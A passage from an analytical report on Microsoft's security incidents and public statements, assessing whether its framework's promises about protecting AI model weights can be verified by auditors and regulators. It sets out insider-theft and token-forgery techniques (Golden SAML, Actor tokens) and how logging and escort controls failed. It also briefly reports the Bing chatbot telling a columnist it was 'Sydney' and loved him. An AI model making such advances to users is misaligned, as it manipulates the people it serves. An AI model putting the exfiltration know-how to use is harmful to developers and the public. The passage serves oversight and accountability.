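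Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September. Two weeks later, engineers began restarting the programs at intervals, which only partly helped, and Techzine dates the final repair to 30 September. Some records are permanently lost, including sign-in records from Entra and alerts from Sentinel, a Microsoft product that monitors for attacks. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had informed every affected customer, but the security analyst Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been notified.

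Microsoft found no link between the logging failure and an attack, and any large provider could have a similar accident. But the failure came at an awkward time, four months after the company had made keeping all security logs for at least two years an objective of its Secure Future Initiative (SFI). A retention rule cannot preserve logs that never arrive. An employee who worked with those systems might have known that logging had failed, while an outside attacker would not have.

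Outside researchers found a smaller gap a year later. Datadog's *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how Microsoft's tool for building AI agents stopped recording certain administrative actions, including some that affected logging itself. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important" and restored the records by 5 October. By March 2026, two of the four kinds of event had again stopped appearing consistently, and Datadog reported that too. This was a fault in a product, so it is weaker evidence about Microsoft's internal logs. It does illustrate a practical difficulty, since nobody receives an alert about an event the system never recorded.

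### Digital escorts on Defense Department systems

The Framework leaves out second-person approval, but Microsoft has used a similar control. For nearly ten years it had one person supervise another's privileged work on some of the US government's most sensitive unclassified systems. In July 2025 ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, revealed how this worked in practice.

The Defense Department requires the people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers around the world, including in China. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, told ProPublica that defence officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans for the work. He considered this prohibitively expensive. Microsoft instead had contractors hire "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who stood between the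 foreign engineer and the government's computers. A typical repair went as follows:

1. An engineer, for example in China, files a ticket to take on the job.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket, and the two meet in a video call.
3. The engineer briefly describes the task and sends the necessary commands.
4. The escort pastes the commands into the government's system.

The escort model was strict in that the engineer never operated the system directly. Microsoft also pointed to automated code reviews and to an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States checks a request. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort model, cited training and audit logs and called the remaining risk "minimal".

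The weak point was the escorts' limited technical knowledge. Insight Global, one of the contractors, advertised the job from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed specific technical skills as only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He described the escort's contribution as "a recording and a witness", and thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

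A recording and a witness help an investigation after the event. This is useful on a government server, where staff can often undo a harmful change, but much less useful for model weights, because finding out who copied them does not bring the copy back. The escort at Insight Global was similarly certain that somebody would catch a malicious update but had "no idea" whether this would happen before it did damage.

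A second person's job could be easier for model weights, because someone approving an export can ask why it is needed without having to read code. But researchers also submit programs to the training cluster all day, and a colleague checking those would face the escort's problem of spotting one harmful instruction among thousands of harmless ones. Approval therefore works best together with the narrow interfaces RAND recommends. The approver also needs the standing to refuse, which is hard to expect of a low-paid contractor supervising a senior engineer.

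Several people had warned that the arrangement was risky. A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed it before it began, and a project manager who helped hire the first escorts doubted that the pay would attract people with the right skills. The escort repeatedly told Microsoft about the knowledge gap, most recently in April 2025, and was thanked for raising it. These three spoke anonymously, so their accounts are hard to check, but Erickson described much the same gap under his own name. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. The inspector general of the department's IT agency closed the case and referred it to management.

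This history weakens the promise that employees can report concerns, which is one of the Framework's few safeguards against complacent managers. People reported concerns about the escorts for years, but Microsoft kept using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud until three days after a journalist published the story.

A week after its first article, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had an arrangement similar to the Defense Department's for a cloud service used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft said it would take similar steps there. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they did not use staff in China to support federal customers, and Google said it had no escort programme. These are the companies' own statements, but they suggest that Microsoft had alternatives, though more expensive ones.

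Microsoft defended the practice even after changing it, telling ProPublica that it had "tightly monitored" the sessions and added further protections. ProPublica reported that in August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an outside audit, a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had done any harm. No public evidence shows that they did. In a 2026 podcast episode, ProPublica said the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

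In September, the department issued new rules requiring escorts on its cloud systems to be technically qualified in whatever they give access to, according to ProPublica. The logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted, and record the commands they run. The department also banned staff in China from this work, and in December 2025 Congress enacted a ban covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, ProPublica reported.

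The rules on qualifications and logs would suit model weights well because they make supervision specific enough for an auditor to check. Microsoft said it was committed to implementing them for the Pentagon, but when it revised the Framework five months later, it promised nothing comparable for weights. The Framework also limits access by type of work, so a core researcher from any country could qualify. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. A loyal employee with access to weights could face the same pressure, and a background check at hiring would not reveal it.

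Microsoft told ProPublica it assumes that anyone with access to its production systems "can pose a risk", whether intentionally or not. This is the right starting point for protecting model weights. But Microsoft staffed the escort programme, a control built on that assumption, with people who could not do the job.

### A flaw in the login system Microsoft itself uses

Microsoft uses its own product, Entra ID, to control access to its systems, so a flaw in it matters more for protecting model weights than one in SharePoint. *One Token to rule them all*, by the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, describes a flaw that could have let him take over nearly any organisation that used Entra ID.

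The vulnerability combined two weaknesses. Microsoft's services used internal passes called Actor tokens to act on a user's behalf when communicating with each other. An old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which organisation they came from. With a token from his own test environment, Mollema could have posed as any user in another organisation, including the most powerful administrators. He tried the individual steps only in environments he had permission to use.

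The missing check resembles the one that Storm-0558 exploited, since in both cases Microsoft's software accepted a genuine credential without checking whether it was valid for the account it opened. SFI already aimed to have tokens checked by standard software, and Practical 365 pointed out that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the programme.

Microsoft was at least working on the underlying problem. On 8 July, six days before Mollema's report, a deputy security chief at the company wrote that it had dealt with more than 1,000 cases of applications with excessive privileges, according to The Stack. After the report, Microsoft sped up its retirement of the old protocol. The stolen 2016 key, the forgotten test account and this interface all belonged to ageing systems that Microsoft had not finished replacing. Its newest AI clusters should contain fewer such leftovers, although they may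 still rely on a login system that contains some.

Mollema noted that Microsoft's organisation would probably have been among the first an attacker reached, because its consultants often have guest accounts with customers. An attacker with administrator rights there could have taken control of resources in Azure. If Microsoft had kept model weights among those resources, a well-kept access list would have offered little protection, since the attacker could have rewritten it. Isolated networks or a required second approval outside the administrator's control might still have stopped a theft.

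Microsoft opened a case on the day Mollema reported the flaw and had a fix running worldwide three days later, a speed SecurityWeek commended. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. That is stronger evidence that no one changed an organisation's settings, which usually leaves a trace, than that no one read them. The system kept no log when it issued an Actor token, and customers had no record of data read through the old interface.

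### Attacks in November 2026

Two recent attacks involved Microsoft's AI software and its login system. On 19 November 2026, the German report *Microsofts KI-Framework verteilt Malware* (2026) described how unknown attackers had infected Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, with malware that then reached users.

The attack concerns who can alter software before Microsoft distributes it. Wiz had warned of such tampering in 2023, when its researchers found that they could have overwritten published model files. The attackers either got in where SFI's approval rule for code changes did not apply or found a way past it. A toolkit of this kind does not contain the weights of Microsoft's large models, but AI engineers install such toolkits on their own machines, so malware in one can reach people with access to weights.

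Four days later, *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) reported a breach involving Entra that exposed data about customers' tenants and administrators' emails, which raised the risk of phishing. The stolen data is unrelated to model weights, but a list of administrators is useful to anyone who wants to impersonate one. The breach is also a setback in the area where SFI reports its best figures. Phishing-resistant logins do not prevent a leak of the login service's own data.

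### How to weigh the incidents

A count of incidents would be a poor measure of Microsoft's security. Governments and companies worldwide depend on its systems, so intelligence services attack them constantly, and Microsoft pays outside researchers to look for flaws. An AI developer with weaker controls could easily have fewer known incidents because fewer people are probing its systems. The count also leaves out failed attacks. Most of Midnight Blizzard's password guesses during its February 2024 surge must have failed, but Microsoft has not published how many it stopped.

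Outsiders' methods of finding problems also skew the evidence. Wiz scans the open internet, and Mollema worked from his own test environment. Neither method could reveal that too many people have access to a training cluster, or that a researcher has copied a model. The escort programme became public because people with inside knowledge talked to a reporter. The absence of a known insider theft is therefore much weaker evidence than the absence of, for example, another exposed storage link.

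How quickly Microsoft found and repaired each problem is more informative than the number of problems.

| Case | Time before discovery or report | Time from then to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Link to 38 terabytes | Almost three years | Two days |
| Midnight Blizzard | About seven weeks | Attack still under way two months later |
| Lost logs | Three days | 25 days |
| Digital escorts | Nearly ten years before publication | Three days for the Defense Department |
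| Entra ID flaw | Unknown | Three days |
| Copilot Studio logs | At least four days | About a month, with a partial relapse |

Microsoft usually acts fast once an outsider reports a specific problem to it or publishes one, though both logging faults took weeks. Its response may have improved somewhat, since changing the login code worldwide in three days in 2025 was harder than cancelling one link in two days in 2023, but the cases are too few and the repairs too different to establish a trend.

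Discovering problems is the weaker half of Microsoft's record. Microsoft found the Midnight Blizzard intrusion and the lost logs itself, but outsiders found the storage link, the Entra flaw and the Copilot Studio gap. Late discovery did harm, but for most of these problems Microsoft could still limit the damage by canceling the link or correcting the code. It would have far less time to stop someone from copying model weights. An employee with permission to access them could copy a model the size of MAI-Base-2 in a little over six hours over a one-gigabit connection with no cap on outgoing data.

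## How accurate Microsoft's public statements on security and AI oversight have been

Outsiders cannot inspect the controls on Microsoft's model weights, so anyone who relies on the Framework must trust what the company says about them. Microsoft's earlier statements give some idea of how reliable its word is. In three cases, later evidence contradicted or complicated what it had told the public, a government or Congress. A statement that was false from the start, a slow correction and a broken promise would each have different implications for the Framework.

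### The crash dump that Microsoft never found

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that its technical investigation into the key stolen by Storm-0558 "has concluded". According to Microsoft, a system that signed consumer logins crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. Crash dumps should leave out secrets, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the exact timing of events) let the key into this one. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging system on the corporate network, and scanners did not detect the key. Microsoft said Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging system.

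Microsoft had no logs of the theft and called its account of the final step only "the most probable mechanism". But it stated as a finding that the dump contained the key, and it wrote that it had corrected three of the faults in the chain of events. A customer would have concluded that Microsoft knew how the key was stolen and had fixed the problem.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had only worked out that such a sequence was technically feasible and had never found a dump containing the key. Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and told the Board so in November 2023, but it considered the errors "not material". When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations about a correction would disclose privileged legal advice. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the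 original post and as the Board was finishing its review.

Besides addressing the missing dump, Microsoft wrote in its correction that the race condition affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key was in it. In September it had described moving dumps out as consistent with its standard process, but in March it explained that it had meant the process did not prohibit this at the time. It also reported "limitations" in its scanning tools, although six months earlier it had listed a scanning failure as corrected. It did not mention that it had known about the central error since the autumn.

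Lawfare judged that the missing evidence reduced the crash dump theory from "most probable" to "theoretically possible", and that Microsoft had stuck with it anyway. Microsoft could argue that the error made no difference to customers, because the company had already disabled the key and its advice to them stayed the same. The Board argued more convincingly that customers could not judge their own risk without knowing that the way in might still be open.

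The September account was therefore false, probably by mistake, but Microsoft chose to leave it uncorrected. In November it could have added a sentence saying that it had found no such dump, without waiting for the investigation to end. Microsoft corrected the account only after repeated questions from the Board, which lost its members in January 2025.

### What Microsoft got right about the same intrusion

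The September post's explanation of why a consumer key could open enterprise mailboxes was accurate, and neither Microsoft's March correction nor the Board's investigation overturned it. Microsoft could find that fault in its own software, but it had no logs of the event it described incorrectly.

Microsoft's victim totals also held up. In November 2023 it told the Board that the number of affected customers had not changed, and the Board used its figures. These totals are hard to check because only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

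Some of Microsoft's early details changed. It first told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about three affected accounts, but in July it sent warnings to 63 high-profile people in the UK whom the attackers had targeted or compromised. Its initial advice also led British investigators to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from phones and other devices, so they spent two days collecting devices unnecessarily. Such mistakes are common early in an investigation, and Microsoft corrected them within weeks.

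Other statements were accurate but narrow. In July 2023 Microsoft described how the attackers had used the key to read email, but customers also needed to know what else the attackers could have done with it. Wiz then concluded that the attackers could have used the key to sign tokens for many other types of application, and CISA also saw a need for more clarity about what other access the key gave. Similarly, a statement that nobody has stolen any model weights would leave open whether anyone could have stolen them.

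Microsoft was more candid in private. The Board credited it with full cooperation, and investigators who could ask questions learned about the crash dump error four months before customers did. Microsoft was also more open with the public about the Midnight Blizzard attack, which it disclosed promptly and later updated to show more damage than it had first reported.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

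Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their policies in the nine areas listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Microsoft replied that it and OpenAI had run a joint Deployment Safety Board since 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and models that crossed them had to go through a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Staff documented for the joint board how they had identified, measured and managed each model's risks. Microsoft then did its own safety review of the finished product.

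Microsoft wrote that the companies had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot became notorious in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently come across it months earlier. Asked about those users, Microsoft told the news site Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020".

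In 2024 The New York Times reported an allegation that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told the newspaper that the tests had not involved GPT-4. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam's account is second-hand, and it is unclear when Microsoft changed its answer.

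If that account is right, Shaw's denial was false. Somebody at Microsoft must have known which model the company had tested, though Shaw may not have. The statement to Semafor could still be literally true, because it covered only how the tests began in 2020, but it left readers to assume that Indian users had not encountered a newer model.

The more serious allegation is that Microsoft ran the Indian test without the joint board's approval. The company has confirmed which model it used, but not that it skipped the review. The documents prepared for the board would probably show what happened, but they are internal. If the approval was missing, Microsoft broke a rule that it later described to the British government as a working safeguard. Its claim that GPT-4 went through the process could still be true, because the review may have taken place between the test and the public launch.

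Microsoft might also not have considered a small trial a release. In February 2023, Yusuf Mehdi, one of its vice presidents, defended public testing by saying, "You have to get it out and test it with people." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites that remark as an example of companies experimenting on the public. In the Framework, Microsoft promises to have its stronger security measures in place before "deployment". If a trial with real users does not count as deployment, a high-scoring model could be in use before the access limits apply.

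The Indian test is relevant because the Framework also depends on product teams waiting for an internal decision that outsiders cannot see. The test did not expose GPT-4's weights.

### SolarWinds and the warnings before it

In December 2020, news broke that Russian state hackers had hidden malware in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. The malware let them into the networks of US agencies and companies. They then got into some victims' cloud accounts by exploiting a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft product that lets employees log in once for both office servers and cloud programs.

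The product runs on a customer's own server, which holds a private key for signing login tokens. An intruder who takes over the server can copy the key and forge a token for any user, including an administrator. The cloud service accepts the token as proof that the user has already logged in, so multifactor authentication does not stop the intruder. The technique is called Golden SAML, after the format of the tokens. Storm-0558 later did something similar, but with a key belonging to Microsoft rather than to a customer.

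Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had exploited "no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service". He said the attackers had used Golden SAML in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then. He added in written testimony that security professionals at Microsoft, in government and across the industry had learned of the technique "at precisely the same time", from a paper published in 2017.

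In June 2024 ProPublica published a different account from Andrew Harris, who had worked on a Microsoft team that responded to attacks on important customers. Harris said he found the weakness while studying a 2016 breach and reported it before the paper appeared. Microsoft's Security Response Center declined to fix it, reasoning that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. Harris then asked the product team to tell customers to switch off the single login. By his account, a product manager replied that a public warning would alert attackers, and that the change could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon cloud contract and take away an advantage over its rival Okta.

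The 2017 paper by the security company CyberArk showed how to carry out the attack. Harris raised the matter again without success and left Microsoft in August 2020. After the SolarWinds attack became public, Microsoft advised customers to switch off the single login, as Harris had proposed.

Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and his is the only account of what the manager told him. But other evidence supports much of the rest. His former supervisor confirmed referring him to the Security Response Center, and three former colleagues remembered his complaints at the time. A New York police official confirmed that Harris had warned the department, and Harris posted a guarded warning on LinkedIn in 2019, before the attack became public. CyberArk also said it had discussed the weakness before publication in a private group that included at least one Microsoft researcher.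 That statement contradicts Smith's "precisely the same time" and doesn't depend on Harris's account.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that its assessment of the weakness had gone through multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk's experience partly supports this, because other researchers in the private group had asked what the big deal was.

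Smith's claim about vulnerabilities depends on how the term is defined. The attackers exploited none if a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker cross a security boundary and the customer's server is that boundary. But few people listening would have guessed that a Microsoft engineer had spent years warning about the feature the attackers used. Smith's claim about when Microsoft learned of the technique appears to be false, although he may not have known about Harris. Microsoft did not withdraw either claim in its reply to ProPublica.

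ProPublica also provides testimony, absent from the Board's report, about why Microsoft left known weaknesses in place. Nate Warfield, who worked at the Security Response Center for four years from 2016, said that the Azure division promoted people for new features, not for fixing security bugs. Microsoft has since made security part of every employee's performance review, so the incentive to favor features may be weaker now. Harris's complaint that he had nowhere inside the company to take a serious concern is more directly relevant to the Framework, in which employee reporting is one of the few checks on managers.

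### Later commitments to openness

Microsoft has kept several of its promises. In July 2023 it promised to publish an annual report on how it manages AI, and it has since published such reports, including one for 2026. It also expanded free access to security logs, as the Board had asked.

The Board also wanted providers to list every cloud vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, even if customers had nothing to install. Providers often leave such flaws out, so customers never learn that they were exposed. In June 2024 Microsoft promised to list critical cloud flaws whether or not customers needed to act. This is a real change, though it falls short of the Board's request because it excludes less serious flaws. Microsoft did list the Entra ID flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema reported in 2025.

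Another commitment is harder to reconcile with what Microsoft did later. In its 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft wrote that it was preparing to have independent experts red-team any new and highly capable models it might train, testing them before release for dangerous capabilities, including in biosecurity and cybersecurity. When Microsoft AI released MAI-Thinking-1 in 2026, however, it described structured tests of dangerous capabilities as "out of scope". Microsoft could argue that the model was not capable enough to qualify, or that less formal testing covered the same ground. Its advertising of the model as "frontier-class" would weaken the first argument.

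Microsoft now supports much more outside scrutiny. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for independent assessment of powerful models and mandatory government testing of the most advanced ones before release. Microsoft has also agreed to work with the UK's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Such tests could catch a misleading statement about what a model can do, but they would not normally reveal how many employees can copy it.

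### "Model weights are encrypted"

The Framework's sentence on encryption omits the qualifier "where applicable," which Microsoft used with the British government in 2023. The claim sounds firmer as a result, but it is less informative because it no longer specifies the type of encryption. It also gives no date for the last check, and because it appears among requirements for high-scoring models, it may describe a future obligation rather than current practice.

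The sentence is probably true in its narrowest sense. Microsoft can check in its own systems whether stored files are encrypted, much as it could check the software fault it explained correctly in September 2023. A deliberate lie would also be risky, since false statements can carry legal penalties. But the earlier cases suggest several ways the sentence could mislead without anyone lying.

| Problem | Earlier example | How it could affect the encryption claim |
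|---|---|---|
| False when published | The crash dump said to contain the key | Microsoft assumes that every team follows its encryption policy, but one team keeps unencrypted copies |
| Corrected late | Six months to withdraw the crash dump account | Engineers switch off encryption to speed up training, and the sentence stays online |
| Commitment not kept | The test in India, if it lacked approval | A team starts using a high-scoring model before the required encryption is in place |
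| True only on a narrow definition | "No vulnerability" in the SolarWinds attack | Microsoft encrypts the weights on disk but not while the model is running |

The narrow definition is the most likely problem, because the wording already allows it. A late correction would be the hardest for outsiders to notice. Microsoft has promised to publish material revisions of the Framework within 30 days, but that deadline would not apply if its practice changed and the text did not.

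Microsoft could make the claim much stronger without helping anyone steal its models. For example, it could state that on a given date it had scanned every system approved to store the weights of its most capable models and found no unencrypted copies. An auditor could check that statement, and a later discovery could prove it wrong.

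## Whether laws, auditors or regulators can check the Framework's claims

When Microsoft first published the Framework in February 2025, no AI law could penalise it for breaking its promises about model weights. California and the European Union now have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three address theft by insiders as well as outsiders. They differ most in how much a regulator learns about how the weights are protected.

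| | California | New York | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training compute that brings a model into scope | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
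| What the regulator routinely receives about weight security | The published framework | The published framework, unless the regulator asks for more | An unredacted report on the measures in place |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For employees who handle the most serious risks | None in the act | Listed as a sign of a healthy risk culture |

### What California and New York require

*California SB 53* (2025), also known as the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same clause but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

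Neither state sets a minimum standard of security. The state can fine a developer for breaking its promises, but the developer chooses what to promise, so it has a reason to keep the wording loose. Microsoft's promise to limit access to weights "other than for core research" would be hard to break, because Microsoft decides both how strict the limit is and what counts as core research. The Framework may not satisfy New York's demand for detail, since it covers the weights of high-scoring models in a few sentences.

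Both states also prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks. If an investigator found unencrypted copies of a model that Microsoft had described as encrypted, Microsoft could avoid a penalty by showing that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This would be a good defence for a company that had relied on a careful internal check, but not for one that had never checked. Neither state expressly requires a developer to correct a statement it later discovers to be false, which was the problem with the crash dump account.

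California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. A developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe. If an employee copied a model and sold it to a foreign government, Microsoft could lawfully withhold the theft from California's regulators until such harm occurred. New York uses the same definition but requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

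Regulators do not routinely see much more than the public does. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must keep the full text for five years, but neither state requires it to give that text to regulators. Developers also send the states confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They could mention a security weakness there, but the states do not ask them who can access the weights.

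Only California's attorney general can sue for the act's penalties. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism fits Microsoft's history, since the public learned about the digital escorts from people who talked to a journalist.

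The whistleblower rules are among the most useful parts of California's law. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general that the company has broken its own framework. If the company then punishes the employee, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A storage administrator who notices that too many people can open the weights might not hold a job that qualifies, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply. The escort who repeatedly warned Microsoft worked for a contractor and would not have qualified. It is uncertain how far a California employment law protects staff at Microsoft's headquarters in Washington State.

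EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November. A separate office in the state's Department of Financial Services will handle incident reports and may write rules requiring developers to submit more information. Those rules could eventually tell New York more than California knows about how developers protect model weights. However, the law might not survive in its present form. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the US Justice Department could challenge it, following a White House order aimed at curbing such state laws.

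### Whether the state laws cover Microsoft

Microsoft easily exceeds the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large", but its models may not be large enough for the laws to apply. Going by the published training figures, MAI-Base-2 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold in either state's law. If Microsoft has trained nothing larger, a false statement in the Framework would break neither law. More general laws against deceiving customers or investors might still apply.

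Microsoft could nevertheless be in scope already. Both states count a developer as soon as it starts training a model meant to exceed the threshold, so starting to train a larger successor to MAI-Base-2 would be enough. They also add the computing used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. If this includes a run by another company, Microsoft could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's largest models.

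Microsoft does not say in the Framework whether either law covers any of its models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers have until 1 January to register with New York on a site that opened in November, and that the state must publish a list of those that do. If Microsoft is on the list, it presumably accepts that New York's law applies to it, but if it is missing, outsiders will still have to guess whether its models are too small.

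Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first in any US state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audits start in 2028 and the auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must assess internal controls and have no financial conflicts, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report.

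An auditor with those powers could compare Microsoft's access list with the names of people who do core research. But the audit measures compliance with the developer's own framework, so Microsoft could pass with a long list if it defined core research broadly enough. None of this applies unless Microsoft counts as a large frontier developer in Illinois.

### What the European AI Office can see

The EU is the regulator most likely to have authority over Microsoft's current models, because MAI-Base-2 probably exceeds the EU's threshold for stricter duties and MAI-Thinking-1 comes close.

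Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Kroet (2025) reported that Microsoft was among the first 26 companies to sign it and had done so by 1 August 2025. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If Microsoft withdrew, it would still have to comply with the AI Act and would have to show in some other way that it did.

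The Code is much more specific about insiders than the Framework. Signatories set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of the resulting measures, including background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and isolated environments called sandboxes. Signatories must also restrict entry to data centres and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another but must explain why the substitute works as well.

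Those explanations go into a Model Report, which the company must give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the report describes every security measure in place and how closely they match guidance such as RAND's study of weight theft. It also includes any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company normally submits the report by the time the model goes on sale, and may redact only what national security law requires. The company must generally send an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

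For a Microsoft model in scope, this report should settle questions that the Framework leaves open, such as whether "encrypted" includes weights in use and how close the company comes to a particular RAND level. The public does not see the same version. Microsoft writes the report, so the AI Office would be relying on the company's word unless it asked for evidence or the report included an outside review. The report is due only when a model reaches the market, so someone could steal the weights during months of training before the AI Office had read anything about their protection.

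The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among them. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a company that supplies misleading information in reply to a formal request. A fine of 3% of Microsoft's turnover would come to billions of dollars, a far stronger deterrent than the American penalties. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

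### What a security certificate covers

Microsoft already pays outside auditors to examine its security. The Framework refers to a catalogue of standards that Microsoft's products meet, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and ISO 42001. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that a company identifies its risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its controls. ISO 42001 sets similar requirements for managing AI. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. For the more demanding type of report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. Companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

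The company defines the scope of each of these audits. A certificate for Azure could cover the buildings, the hardware and the standard storage service without covering which researchers can open model weights stored there. Microsoft writes that its "products" hold the certificates, but a cluster for training its own models is not a product, and Microsoft does not state in the Framework that any certificate covers one.

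The certificates provide some evidence about the cloud the models run on. An auditor who samples access reviews across Azure might notice if managers approved them without checking. But none of these standards limits how many people may open a company's most valuable file, so an auditor could find that Microsoft follows its access policy perfectly even if that policy gives a thousand people access.

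### Five years of questions about a government cloud

US federal reviewers once asked Microsoft to show in detail how it encrypts data in one of its cloud services. They never got an answer that satisfied them, but the government approved the service anyway.

The service was GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government information. It needed authorisation from FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. ProPublica reported on the review in March 2026, using internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. According to its report, FedRAMP asked Microsoft in 2020 for diagrams showing how data moves through each part of the service and where it is encrypted. Microsoft replied that this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online alone. After several months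 they received a paper on encryption strategy that didn't show where data is encrypted and decrypted. Members of the review team said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that kind of detail.

FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. A new director restarted it the following summer with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. That team finished reviewing two of the many services in the package. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it repaired them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because federal agencies were already using it, with a cover report that warned those agencies of unknown risks.

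Private auditors had approved the service earlier. Microsoft had paid two firms, first Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess it. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both had privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer questions. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, does not consider the payment arrangement an inherent conflict of interest.

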